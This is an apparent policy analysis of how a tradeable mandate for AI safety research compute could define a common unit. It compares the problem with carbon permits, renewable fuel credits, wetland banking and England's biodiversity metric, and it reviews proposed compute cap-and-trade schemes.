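# Defining a common unit for mandated AI safety research compute

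## Why a tradeable duty needs a common unit

Safety compute is computing power that an AI developer uses for research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Some policy proposals would have governments require a minimum amount, usually a fixed share of a developer's computing power. A regulator could also let developers trade this duty, so that a company that did more than its share could sell the surplus to one that did less. Environmental regulators have allowed such trading for decades, mainly because it makes a rule cheaper to meet. Trading works only if a unit of the seller's safety compute can substitute for a unit of the buyer's, and nobody has yet settled what that unit would be.

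### What developers use compute for

A frontier AI company uses its chips to answer customers' requests, to do capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods), and to do safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats these uses as shares of one stock of chips, so a larger share for safety must come from customers or capability research. In the paper's worked example, capability research gets 50 per cent, customers 45 and safety 5. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumed these shares rather than measuring them.

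Inside one company, chips are largely interchangeable. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", though Anthropic also warns there that it could end up with leased or dedicated equipment that suits its needs poorly. Trade between companies is harder because they may use different chips, models and accounting methods.

People who measure compute mostly use one of two units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and a total of FLOP measures work done. The totals are very large. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters (the numbers that developers adjust in training) needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to handle an average query of 750 tokens, or pieces of text. Training the largest models, they add, is approaching 10²⁷ FLOP. A chip-hour is simpler: one AI chip reserved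 or running for one hour, whatever its speed. Getting from chip-hours to FLOP takes two more facts, the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that peak that the work achieves:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A chip with a third of that peak speed does a third as much at the same utilisation, though each has used one chip-hour.

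A safety share is safety compute divided by a stated total, and the choice of total changes the result a good deal. In Gan's example, safety takes 5 per cent of all compute. As a share of research compute alone, excluding compute used for customers, the same chips come to 5 parts in 55, or about 9 per cent.

### Why regulators allow trade

Suppose two developers each owe 10 units of safety compute, and a unit costs the first $1 million and the second $3 million. The first might have lower costs because it has idle chips or a team with experiments ready to run. If each developer meets its own duty, the total cost is $40 million. If the first does all 20 units, the total cost is $20 million and the public still gets 20 units. Both companies gain if the second pays the first $2 million a unit to do its share. The second pays $20 million instead of $30 million. The first spends $20 million on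 the work and receives $20 million, so its net cost is zero instead of $10 million. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which developer has lower costs, because both developers have an incentive to find out.

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* describes the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply sold their surplus allowances, and those that could not had to pay. Christoph puts the fall in emissions covered by the scheme at roughly 47 per cent. That fall is mainly evidence about the limit on emissions, which regulators tightened after a bad start. Trade changes how much it costs companies to stay within the limit.

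This arithmetic assumes that all 20 units do the same amount for safety. Suppose instead that the first developer has another way to earn a unit, such as rerunning an old automated test on a model that has passed it many times. This work costs a quarter as much and does a quarter as much for safety, but the regulator's definition counts it the same as the original work. The second developer has no such option.

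| | Total cost ($ million) | Units on the register | Safety received, in full units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units alike, no trade | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| All units alike, trade | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| First developer uses the cheap kind, no trade | 32.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| First developer uses the cheap kind, trade | 5 | 20 | 5 |

The bad definition does harm even without trade, but the harm is limited to the first developer's own 10 units. With trade, the second developer's duty moves to where a unit is cheapest, which is where the definition is weakest. The public's loss then doubles from 7.5 units to 15, although the register looks the same in every row.

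Buyers in an ordinary market notice poor quality because they use what they buy. A power station that buys wet coal finds out when it tries to burn it, and changes supplier. A developer that buys safety credits is buying compliance, so it may never read the research, and a poor unit satisfies the regulator as well as a good one does. The seller and buyer both benefit, and the loss falls on people outside the trade. This is why economists want the units in such a market to be homogeneous, or fungible, meaning alike enough that the regulator loses nothing when one unit replaces another.

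### Permits for a harm, credits for a duty

Carbon markets mostly use a cap with permits. The regulator limits total emissions and issues a fixed number of permits, each giving the right to emit, for example, one tonne. Companies can trade these permits but, as Bornstein and Bedi stress, can't generate new ones. They contrast this with credit programmes, in which the regulator sets a baseline for emissions and a company that stays below it earns credits for the difference. The number of credits isn't fixed, and total emissions can still rise as new companies arrive and earn credits.

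A safety mandate would also use credits, but it would set a minimum rather than a cap. A developer would have to do at least a certain amount of safety research and could sell credits for any research beyond that.

This makes the unit harder to police. The regulator issues permits, so nobody doubts that they are genuine, and inspectors only have to measure how much a company emits. A credit is based on a company's claim to have done more than it had to. A company with a minimum duty gains by counting too much, rather than too little as under a cap, and it can sell each extra doubtful unit that it gets past the regulator.

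Credits can also reward work that would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer owes 10 units and would do 15 with or without the rule. It sells 5 to a competitor that also owes 10, and the competitor then does only 5 of its own. Together they deliver the required 20 units, but without trade they would have delivered 25. A regulator could respond by giving credit only for growth. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contains a similar condition for a tax break, under which spending on AI security research qualifies only where it exceeds the company's spending in the previous year. But a company that began early and spent heavily gets nothing for continuing at the same level.

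### What a tonne of methane is worth

Carbon dioxide is close to an ideal unit for trade. It mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a Polish power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from a Spanish cement works. Including other gases in the same market is harder, because a tonne of methane has a very different effect on the climate from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The usual remedy is a conversion factor, which turns an amount of one thing into an equivalent amount of another. For greenhouse gases the factor is the global warming potential, and the resulting unit is the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

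To work out the factor, scientists imagine releasing one kilogram of the gas and one kilogram of carbon dioxide at the same moment. They add up the extra heat that each traps over a chosen number of years and divide:

global warming potential = heat trapped by 1 kg of the gas over the period ÷ heat trapped by 1 kg of carbon dioxide over the same period

Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while it lasts, but it has a lifetime of about 12 years, whereas some carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Methane's value relative to carbon dioxide therefore falls as the period gets longer. The 2021 Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives methane from fossil sources a value of 82.5 over 20 years and 29.8 over 100 years. Methane from other sources, such as cattle, has values of about 80 and 27.

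In a market, this choice of period changes how much companies may emit. Suppose that a gas company stops a leak of 1,000 tonnes of methane and sells the credits to a power company, which may then emit an equivalent amount of additional carbon dioxide. That amount is 29,800 tonnes on the 100-year factor and 82,500 tonnes on the 20-year factor, so using the shorter period lets the power company emit 52,700 tonnes more for the same leak.

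The choice of period can't be settled by physics alone, because it depends on how much weight one gives to the next two decades against the rest of the century. Governments have mostly chosen 100 years. They also had to agree on which IPCC assessment to use, and countries that report under the Paris Agreement use the value of 28 from the previous one. A market can work with a slightly outdated number as long as everyone uses the same one.

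Even so, methane and carbon dioxide share a physical quantity, the heat they trap, and the argument is about how many years of it to count. No one knows how to measure such a shared quantity for two safety experiments, so compute is the obvious substitute.

### Four tests for a unit of safety compute

A unit that two developers could trade would have to pass four tests:

1. Developers can count it.
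2. It converts across chips and models.
3. Equal amounts buy roughly equal safety.
4. Outsiders can check it.

Compute looks relatively easy to count. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute suits regulation partly because it is easy to measure and report, and Christoph points out that cloud providers already track usage to the chip-hour. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), many large companies also log compute by project. CSET wants common accounting standards so that readers can compare the main items in these accounts across sectors.

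A meter on a chip measures how much compute a project uses, but somebody still has to decide which projects count as safety research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects most research to mix safety and capability work. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and a better product. An exact count of chip-hours is not much help if half the project is arguably capability work.

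Converting between chips is like using warming potential to convert between gases, and regulators have some practice at it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for chips going to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. The rule covers two generations of Nvidia chips, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at roughly the equivalent of 760 H100s, which are chips from the older generation. Converting between models has had less attention. In one chip-hour, a developer might run a great many test questions on a small model or far fewer on a large one. Which of these counts as more depends on whether the unit is hours, operations or questions.

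The greatest doubts are about whether equal units of compute produce equal safety. Even within one company, later units may add less safety than earlier ones. Gan assumes that half of a developer's safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. On that assumption, raising the share from 5 to 10 per cent doubles the safety compute but speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

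Gan's model covers a single company, but it can be roughly extended to two companies of equal size. If both go from 5 to 10 per cent, their extra learning adds up to 0.41 of one company's original pace. If one stays at 5 and pays the other to go to 15, the extra learning is 0.37, about 12 per cent less from the same number of chips. The exact figures mean little because the curve is assumed, but any curve that flattens would show less learning when one company does all the extra research. The $20 million saving in the opening example was calculated as if the first developer's twentieth unit were as good as its tenth. Trading can also change whose models the research protects. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms everyone equally, but a seller's safety findings may do nothing for the buyer's models if the seller doesn't share them.

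The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and calls for this to be done without exposing a developer's secrets or weakening its security. Its list of things to verify includes the size and speed of a developer's computing resources and whether the developer carried out specified safety tests. The computing resources are probably much easier to verify. An inspector can establish that 1,000 chips ran for a week without learning what the work was for. But the AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, partly because the company knows so much more about the work.

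The third and fourth tests are hard to meet together. A plain chip-hour is fairly easy to check but doesn't measure safety. A regulator could instead weight each project's chip-hours by how much experts think the project contributes to safety, which should make equal amounts of the unit closer to equal in safety value. But an outsider would then have to check the experts' judgement as well as the chip-hours.

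### Why a percentage rule without trade needs less

If developers must each devote 5 per cent of their compute to safety and may not trade, they can measure compute in different units. Suppose one company uses 5,000 of its 100,000 chip-hours for safety, and another spends $50 million of a $1 billion compute budget. Both shares are 5 per cent because the units cancel, so the regulator doesn't have to decide how many dollars equal a chip-hour.

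If the second company falls one percentage point short and buys a point from the first, it covers a $10 million shortfall with one per cent of the first company's compute. That is 1,000 chip-hours, which would be worth $3,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Companies of different sizes therefore cannot swap percentage points. They would have to trade an absolute amount, so the regulator again needs a common unit.

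Even without trade, a company's safety compute and total compute have to be measured in the same unit, and a chip-hour on one chip can represent much more computation than a chip-hour on another. If a company has 100 chips, 80 of them three times as fast as the other 20, and gives safety researchers 10 of the slow ones, the safety share is 10 per cent by chip-hours. By operations, at equal utilisation, it is 10 parts in 260, or just under 4 per cent. A regulator would want to rule on which measure to use, and on whether the total includes compute used by customers. But without trade, a company that overstates its share in this way only falls short of its own duty, because it can't sell the difference.

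### What exists so far

Safety duties and tradeable permits have been proposed separately. The AI Futures Project's August proposals include a safety share that would start at about 5 per cent and might rise to 25. A company could meet it partly by donating compute to safety nonprofits, but the plan doesn't provide for buying credits from a competitor. The AI Futures Project published a further plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in November 2026, so those percentages may not be its latest. Christoph proposes a cap with tradeable permits for high-stakes training runs, and Bornstein and Bedi propose one for serving customers.

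The companies' own proposals do not seem to include a tradeable safety duty either. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) lists five proposals from that essay. They include mandatory risk assessments and a possible waiting period before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, but no safety share or credit scheme.

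A web search and a search of research preprints in late 2026 found no published scheme for trading safety-compute credits between developers. Neither search covered the press, and both could have missed a scheme that uses a different name.

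## Renewable fuel and wetland credits: two ways of trading unlike things

Regulators already run markets in unlike things. The United States requires fuel companies to meet a percentage quota for renewable fuel and lets them trade credits for products as different as corn ethanol and landfill gas. Several countries let a builder who destroys a wetland or meadow pay for another one elsewhere. Fuels all contain energy, which a laboratory can measure, but two meadows share no such quantity, so the designers of habitat markets had to invent one.

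### From a national volume to a refiner's duty

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2006, which applies to companies that refine or import gasoline and diesel. It closely parallels a tradeable safety share, because each company owes a percentage but settles it with an absolute number of credits.

The EPA begins with a national volume. For 2026 the total is 26.81 billion gallons, according to the EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026), with every fuel expressed as an equivalent amount of ethanol. The agency then turns this into a percentage of the country's fossil fuel:

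percentage = required renewable volume ÷ (projected gasoline and diesel − renewable fuel included in that projection − fuel from exempt small refineries)

Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power* puts the 2026 result at 15.5 per cent, which implies a denominator of about 173 billion gallons. Each refiner or importer multiplies this percentage by the fossil gasoline and diesel it produces or imports. The denominator is a forecast, so if these companies supply 2 per cent less fossil fuel than the EPA expects, the total duty is also 2 per cent lower.

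Companies meet the duty with Renewable Identification Numbers, or RINs. One RIN stands for a gallon of ethanol or the equivalent amount of another fuel. A producer creates RINs when it makes or sells a batch of fuel and records them in the EPA's electronic register. An importer creates them when the fuel enters the country. The RINs stay attached to the fuel until a refiner buys it or a blender mixes it into gasoline or diesel. The owner can then sell them separately, so a refiner with no biodiesel nearby can buy RINs from somebody else's. To comply, each refiner retires the RINs it owes, and nobody can use them again.

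Companies can also carry some unused RINs into the following year. The EPA's latest rule, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), puts the number carried over at about 3.6 billion, excluding the cellulosic category. A large stock of old credits lets companies comply without anyone making new fuel. The stock had grown partly because the EPA excused many small refineries from their duties for 2023 to 2025, which left the RINs they would have retired on the market. The agency responded by adding about 2 billion RINs to everyone else's duties for 2026 and 2027, or 70 per cent of what it had excused. The exemptions for 2025 then exceeded its estimate. Biomass Magazine's *EPA proposes 2 options for reallocating waived 2025 RFS blending obligations* reports that in October 2026 the agency proposed adding back another 770 million. EconoTimes' *Fuel Retailers Urge EPA To Finalize 770 Million-RIN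 Biofuel Plan* (2026) shows that the plan was still not final in early December.

### Converting fuels by energy

A gallon of one fuel can earn more RINs than a gallon of another. The multiplier is the fuel's equivalence value. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How are equivalence values assigned to renewable fuel?*, ethanol has a value of 1.0, biodiesel 1.5 and renewable diesel 1.7. Producers make both diesels from vegetable oils and animal fats, but they react the oil with methanol to make biodiesel and treat it with hydrogen to make renewable diesel. A company with a fuel that isn't on the list applies for a value, which the EPA calculates like this:

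equivalence value = (renewable content ÷ 0.972) × (energy content ÷ 77,000), rounded to the nearest tenth

Renewable content is the fraction of the fuel's energy that comes from biomass, and energy content is measured in British thermal units (Btu) per gallon. The two constants are the values for the ethanol that companies blend into gasoline, so the formula gives that ethanol a value of exactly 1.

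The equivalence value for renewable diesel was wrong for years. In the 2026 rule, the EPA explained that it had overlooked the hydrogen used in production, nearly all of which comes from fossil natural gas. Some of that hydrogen ends up in the fuel, so producers were earning renewable credits for fossil content. The listed value of 1.7 requires a minimum energy content of 123,500 Btu per gallon. If all of that energy is renewable, the formula gives 1.65, which rounds up to 1.7. The EPA now estimates that 93.9 per cent of the energy is renewable on average, which lowers the result to 1.549, rounded to 1.5.

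The EPA therefore cut the value from 1.7 to 1.5 from 1 January 2027. It also set a value of 1.5 for renewable jet fuel, most of which had been earning 1.6. By the agency's new figure, a gallon of renewable diesel had been earning about 13 per cent too many credits.

Because the values are rounded, a gallon with the same renewable content but 45 Btu more than the 123,500 in the example would get 1.6 and earn nearly 7 per cent more. The EPA acknowledges that some renewable diesel deserves 1.6, but it deliberately chose the lower number as the default. Producers whose fuel deserves more have a good reason to apply with test results. If the default were 1.6, producers with poorer fuel would have no reason to come forward.

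### Duties inside duties

A gallon of ethanol holds the same energy however much greenhouse gas was released in making it. The law therefore also sorts renewable fuels by how much they reduce emissions over their life cycle, compared with the fossil fuel they replace. The usual minimum reduction is 20 per cent for ordinary renewable fuel, 50 per cent for "advanced" fuel, which includes biomass-based diesel, and 60 per cent for cellulosic fuel, which comes from the fibrous parts of plants or from certain wastes.

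Refiners owe a percentage in each category, and the categories are nested. A cellulosic or biomass-based diesel RIN also counts towards the advanced biofuel requirement, and every advanced RIN counts towards the total requirement. A corn ethanol RIN counts only towards the total.

Suppose a refiner produces a billion gallons of fossil gasoline and diesel in 2026. It buys and blends 80 million gallons of corn ethanol, which come with 80 million RINs, and 20 million gallons of biodiesel, which come with 30 million. Rigzone reports the percentages below.

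| Duty | Percentage | RINs owed (million) | How the refiner meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellulosic | 0.79 | 7.9 | Buys 7.9 |
| Biomass-based diesel | 5.24 | 52.4 | Uses 30 from its biodiesel, buys 22.4 |
| Advanced | 6.42 | 64.2 | Counts the 60.3 above, buys 3.9 more |
| All renewable fuel | 15.50 | 155.0 | Counts the 64.2 above, uses 80 from its ethanol, buys 10.8 |

The refiner retires 155 million RINs, including 45 million bought separately from any fuel. Even if it had blended far more ethanol, it would still have needed 64.2 million advanced RINs. Advanced fuel can substitute for ordinary renewable fuel, however, and the EPA expects a good deal of this. The totals for 2026 and 2027 leave room for 15 billion gallons of ordinary renewable fuel a year, mostly corn ethanol. The agency thinks the supply of ordinary fuel will fall short of this and extra advanced fuel will fill the gap.

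Older rules dealt with the difference between fuels by changing the conversion factor instead of creating separate categories. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gave ethanol from cellulosic material or waste a value of 2.5 if producers made it before the end of 2012, and other ethanol a value of 1.0, although both contain the same energy. A refiner could meet a 100-gallon requirement with 40 gallons of the favoured kind, so the bonus encouraged cleaner fuel but led to less renewable fuel overall. With separate categories, the EPA can require some of the cleaner fuel and still count all ethanol at 1.0.

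Regulators also have to update their categories. In 2010 the EPA approved some fuels for the better categories when made by "any" process, because it assumed that every likely process would be clean enough. For one way of making cellulosic fuel, it assumed that factories would run almost entirely on leftovers from their own raw material. Companies later asked it to approve factories that would use a lot of natural gas and grid electricity. The 2026 rule replaces "any" with descriptions of the processes the EPA has assessed, although producers who had already registered keep their approval.

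### Imports, electricity and false credits

In 2025 the EPA proposed a much larger change to the value of a RIN, which would have given imported fuel, and fuel made from foreign crops and fats, half the usual number of RINs. The final rule leaves this out. The agency said that the market needed more time to prepare, and that it intends to introduce the reduction in 2028 or shortly afterwards.

A gallon of imported fuel holds as much energy as a domestic one, but the EPA wants to give it half the credit because it does less for American farmers and energy independence. Yet in the same rule, the EPA turned down requests to give jet fuel extra credit to help a young industry. It said that it had always based equivalence values on energy and renewable content, and that departing from this would invite requests on behalf of many other policy goals. That reasoning seems right, and it seems to apply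 to imports too. If the EPA adopts the half-credit, nobody will be able to tell from a number of RINs how much renewable energy it represents.

Changing a unit also changes every target that uses it. The duty for biomass-based diesel rises from 9.07 billion RINs in 2026 to 9.20 billion in 2027, an increase of 1.4 per cent. But renewable diesel will earn fewer RINs per gallon in 2027, so the minimum fuel needed to meet the duty rises from 5.33 to 5.75 billion gallons, or about 8 per cent.

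Electricity was easy to convert to gallons, but it never generated a RIN. The rules treated 22.6 kilowatt-hours as one gallon, since both contain about 77,000 Btu, and from 2010 they allowed RINs for electricity made from biomass and used in vehicles. But the EPA never registered anyone to create them. One difficulty was that anybody who met the conditions could claim the credit, so two companies might claim the same electricity. The 2026 rule removes electricity altogether, mainly because the EPA now reads the statute as covering only fuels that displace fossil fuel inside a vehicle. The agency added that it would have scrapped these regulations anyway because they were unworkable.

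The scheme's best-known failure was fraud, which also had nothing to do with conversion. In 2011 and 2012 the EPA accused three biodiesel companies of selling a total of about 140 million RINs for fuel that did not exist. The companies were Clean Green Fuel in Maryland (32 million RINs), and Absolute Fuels (48 million) and Green Diesel (60 million) in Texas. Clean Green Fuel had made no biodiesel at all, and in 2013 a federal judge sentenced its owner to more than 12 years in prison. The conversion formula worked as intended, assigning 1.5 credits to each gallon of biodiesel the companies claimed to have made.

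The EPA also required refiners that had used the false RINs to replace them, and many paid penalties. This gave refiners a reason to care whether the fuel behind a credit was real, but many reacted by avoiding small producers, including honest ones. In 2014 the EPA added a voluntary system in which independent auditors check a producer's plant and records. A refiner that buys RINs from an audited producer has a legal defence against penalties if the RINs later prove false. For foreign fuel, the 2026 rule also makes importers jointly liable for certain violations.

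The EPA used a formula to compare fuels by energy, categories to separate them by emissions and, eventually, auditors to check for fraud. Habitat markets need all three, but they have no common unit like the Btu to start from.

### What an acre of wetland leaves out

A builder in the United States who wants a permit to fill in a wetland can often compensate by paying to restore a wetland elsewhere. Some buy credits from a mitigation bank, a site that somebody restores to sell credits. Trading offered a way to meet growing demand for waterside property while keeping the promise, made by successive presidents, of "no net loss" of wetlands.

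*Apples for Oranges* (Salzman and Ruhl, 2001) examines what people in such markets exchange. The regulations called for equal value and function, but Salzman and Ruhl found that most wetland trades counted acres. Acreage is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a wetland does, such as purifying water, refilling underground supplies and holding back floods.

They argue that environmental goods can differ in place, type and time, and a wetland can differ in all three at once. Suppose a builder drains ten acres of marsh just upstream of a town and pays to restore ten acres in empty country, so a register of acres shows no loss. The acres still differ in place, because the old marsh protected thousands of people from floods and the new one protects hardly anyone. The new marsh may also filter less water per acre, which is a difference in type. And the permit may let the builder drain the old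 marsh before anyone knows whether the restoration will work, which is a difference in time.

The same problem arises with air pollution. Salzman and Ruhl also describe Rule 1610, a programme that let oil refineries emit more organic vapour in return for reductions in vapour from vehicles. Both sides of the trade used the same unit of pollution, but vehicles spread their vapour over a wide area, while a refinery concentrates it on its neighbours. Refinery vapour may also cause more cancer, and emissions from the two sources peak at different times.

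A regulator can try to allow for these differences with a ratio. Some of the more sophisticated wetland banks required four or five restored acres for each acre lost. This helps if the new acres do the same job less well, but not if they are in the wrong place, because extra acres that protect nobody from floods don't replace the flood protection that was lost.

Salzman and Ruhl say that when a unit leaves out something important, the regulator has to restrict who may trade what with whom. If those restrictions still can't ensure a fair exchange, someone has to examine individual trades. The market has then become barter, and the public has to trust whoever approves each deal. Salzman and Ruhl think this trust is often misplaced, because the agencies and the traders both lean towards letting trades through. They want more checks both before and after each trade.

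However, according to *Past, Present, and Future of Wetlands Credit Sales*, a review of the American programme, the rules on permits and credit sales had prevented a robust market from developing. A market with few sellers loses much of the cost savings that trade was meant to provide.

### England's biodiversity unit

England has tried to build a better unit than the acre. Most new developments there must leave at least 10 per cent more biodiversity than they found. To measure it, an ecologist uses a calculation tool from the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). *Calculate biodiversity value with the statutory biodiversity metric*, the government's guidance, lists the factors, and the calculation for an existing habitat is a multiplication:

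biodiversity units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024, last updated June 2026) explains the terms. Distinctiveness depends on how rare the habitat type is, how many species it supports and whether those species live anywhere else. Condition compares a patch of habitat with the best state its type can reach. Strategic significance reflects whether the habitat matters in that location.

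A habitat that the developer has only promised to create gets further multipliers. They lower its score if it is difficult to create, will take years to reach the intended condition, or is far from the development. The factors allow for place, type and time, which corresponds quite closely to Salzman and Ruhl's complaint.

Take a site that consists of one hectare of rare meadow, and suppose that it scores 6 for distinctiveness, 2 for condition and 1 for strategic significance. It is worth 12 units, and with the 10 per cent gain the developer owes 13.2. If difficulty and delay together cut the value of a new meadow to 40 per cent, each new hectare of the same quality earns 4.8 units, and the developer needs 2.5 hectares just to replace the old one. (This leaves aside the value of whatever grew on the new land before.)

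Now suppose that ordinary grassland scores 2 for distinctiveness and 2 for condition, or 4 units a hectare. Three hectares of it come to 12 units, the same as the meadow. If the units were truly fungible, a developer could replace rare meadows with larger areas of common grass. Defra doesn't allow this. It requires developers to follow trading rules as well as reaching the right number of units. For habitats that the tool measures by area, these are the main ones:

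| Distinctiveness of the lost habitat | What may replace it |
|---|---|
| Very high | The same habitat type if possible, otherwise a replacement that the authorities agree |
| High | The same habitat type |
| Medium | Medium habitat of the same broad kind, or any habitat from a higher band |
| Low | Any habitat from the same band or a higher one |

Under these rules, at least 12 of the developer's 13.2 units must come from the same type of meadow. The other 1.2 can come from any area habitat. Trade is therefore freest for common habitats and for the extra 10 per cent, where a mistake in the scores would do the least harm.

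Other limits are stricter. The tool produces separate units for areas, hedgerows and watercourses, and developers may not add them together or convert one type into another. Within watercourses, a developer can't make up for damage to a river by improving a canal, and should replace lost chalk river with chalk river. Defra excludes irreplaceable habitats such as ancient woodland from the calculation, and a developer who damages one must agree separate compensation. Officials can relax the trading rules in exceptional cases, such as a large peatland restoration whose benefits the tool doesn't reflect.

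The trading rules are needed even though distinctiveness already raises a rare meadow's score, because a higher score only increases the number of units required to make up for destroying it. Without the rules, enough ordinary grassland could supply those units, and the plants and insects that live only in such meadows would be gone. The scores are also matters of judgement. Ecologists chose a scale on which one habitat is worth three times another, and no measurement could show that the true ratio is two or ten. The guide calls the units "a proxy for biodiversity" and tells users to treat them as relative values.

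*Exploring the Ecological Outcomes of Mandatory Biodiversity Net Gain* (2021), an early evaluation by Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues, used planning documents to compare the habitats on development sites with those that developers promised to provide. The sites were in six English council areas that had adopted the approach before it became national law. The developments promised a gain in units, even though the area of non-urban habitat would fall by 34 per cent. Developers mostly made up the difference by promising smaller, better habitats that would take years to mature. About 95 per cent of the promised units were on the development sites, where the researchers thought councils would struggle to enforce them.

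A smaller area of better habitat may be an improvement, and the metric allows for it. But the researchers compared documents, often before the work had taken place, so their study can't show whether the better habitats were ever created. The loss of land was much more certain than the gain in quality. Councils were also using earlier versions of the metric, and the national scheme may turn out differently.

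### Which scheme safety compute resembles

A regulator could convert chip-hours into FLOP much as the EPA converts gallons into RINs, so compute counted in operations looks more like fuel than habitat. But drivers want fuel mostly for its energy, which can be measured in Btu, whereas the public wants safety findings from compute, and those have no comparable unit.

A regulator could borrow the EPA's nested categories and require each developer to spend some share of its safety compute on kinds of research that experts consider especially valuable. The EPA's categories rest on estimates of greenhouse gas emissions, which scientists can at least check against data on farms and factories. Categories of safety research would rest on expert opinion, as the distinctiveness scores do. The English example suggests that a regulator would therefore want to limit trade between categories.

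That restriction would be harder to apply to AI safety research than it is to land in England, where the tool covers thousands of patches of grassland and many landowners can offer a replacement. Only a handful of companies train the most powerful AI models. If a developer could buy a credit only from another developer doing the same kind of research on similar models, it might find one seller or none.

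## Proposals for tradeable compute permits

Several writers have proposed markets in AI compute, even though such markets would have few traders. Depending on the proposal, developers would trade rights to use electricity, to train risky models or to own chips. Each scheme needs a unit of compute and a way to compare one company's unit with another's, but none measures safety research.

### Allowances measured in megawatts

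Bornstein and Bedi want to make AI less wasteful. They argue that companies compete mostly by building larger models on more chips, which adds to emissions and shuts out academics and small companies. Their cap covers only the compute that large companies use to serve customers, because they think a cap on all compute would damage research. The cap would therefore not apply to safety research either.

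The unit is electric power. A regulator might give a company ten allowances of one megawatt each to use over a year. The allowances are free, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would otherwise move abroad, and the number comes from a formula used in carbon markets:

allowances = past output × benchmark × assistance factor

Past output is the number of FLOP the company used, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs per FLOP. (Power is a rate, so this only makes sense as energy per operation.) The assistance factor can be 1 for everyone, but a regulator could raise it for companies that generate clean energy and lower it for those that burn fossil fuels, broke the rules the year before or acted as monopolists.

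Suppose two companies each did 100 units of computation last year, and the benchmark gives each of them 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs 0.8 allowances per unit, and the other needs 1.25. The efficient company can repeat its 100 units with 80 allowances and sell the remaining 20. It could have done 25 more units with those 20, but the buyer can do only 16. The trade leaves total energy use unchanged and reduces total computation, which is fine if the aim is to limit energy use. If these were safety credits, the trade would reduce the amount of research by 9 units.

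Bornstein and Bedi support the scheme with a small mathematical model, which counts in FLOP instead of power. A company that uses x FLOP gets a better AI model, but with diminishing returns, and pays a constant cost a for each FLOP. It chooses x to maximise

−x⁻ᵏ − ax

where k sets how quickly the returns diminish. The best choice is x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1)). Now let the company buy or sell the right to use a FLOP at price b. Each FLOP it uses costs it a plus the b it could have earned by selling that right, so its best choice falls to (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

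Some of the paper's charts set a or b at 0.01 and the company's allowance at 10. With those values and k = 1, the company uses 10 units of FLOP without the scheme and about 7.1 with it. It sells the unused 2.9 units of its allowance and ends up slightly better off, at −0.183 instead of −0.200.

The size of the allowance doesn't appear in the formula for x, so in this model the price alone reduces use, exactly as a tax of b would. Bornstein and Bedi also choose the price rather than deriving it from supply and demand. If every company were like the one in the example, all of them would want to sell 2.9 units and none would buy, so the price would fall to zero and they would all go back to using 10. The regulator could hold them at 7.1 by issuing each company only that many allowances, but each would then be worse off than before, at −0.212. The model therefore shows that a price on computation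 reduces its use, as expected, and that companies with enough surplus to sell can gain.

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph is more worried about dangerous models. Under his scheme, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them and auction permits. Independent evaluations would then inform a risk multiplier for each developer. He doesn't give a formula, but the simplest version would be:

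permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

If two developers each plan a run of 100 units, the careful one, with a multiplier of 0.8, needs 80 permits, and the riskier one, with a multiplier of 1.5, needs 150. If the riskier developer sells 30 permits to the careful one, it gives up 20 units of training and the careful developer gains 37.5. Total compute rises by 17.5 units, which the regulator accepts because it treats the 20 units given up and the 37.5 gained as equally risky.

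The multiplier is a conversion factor, like the one used to convert methane emissions to carbon dioxide equivalents, but it depends on each developer's safeguards, so evaluators would have to keep measuring it.

The risk multiplier also gives developers a reason to invest in safety. If permits cost $1 million each, cutting the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.2 on a 100-unit run saves $30 million. The developer saves this by getting a better evaluation result, regardless of how much compute the improvement took. The regulator therefore doesn't need a unit of safety compute, but it must quantify risk.

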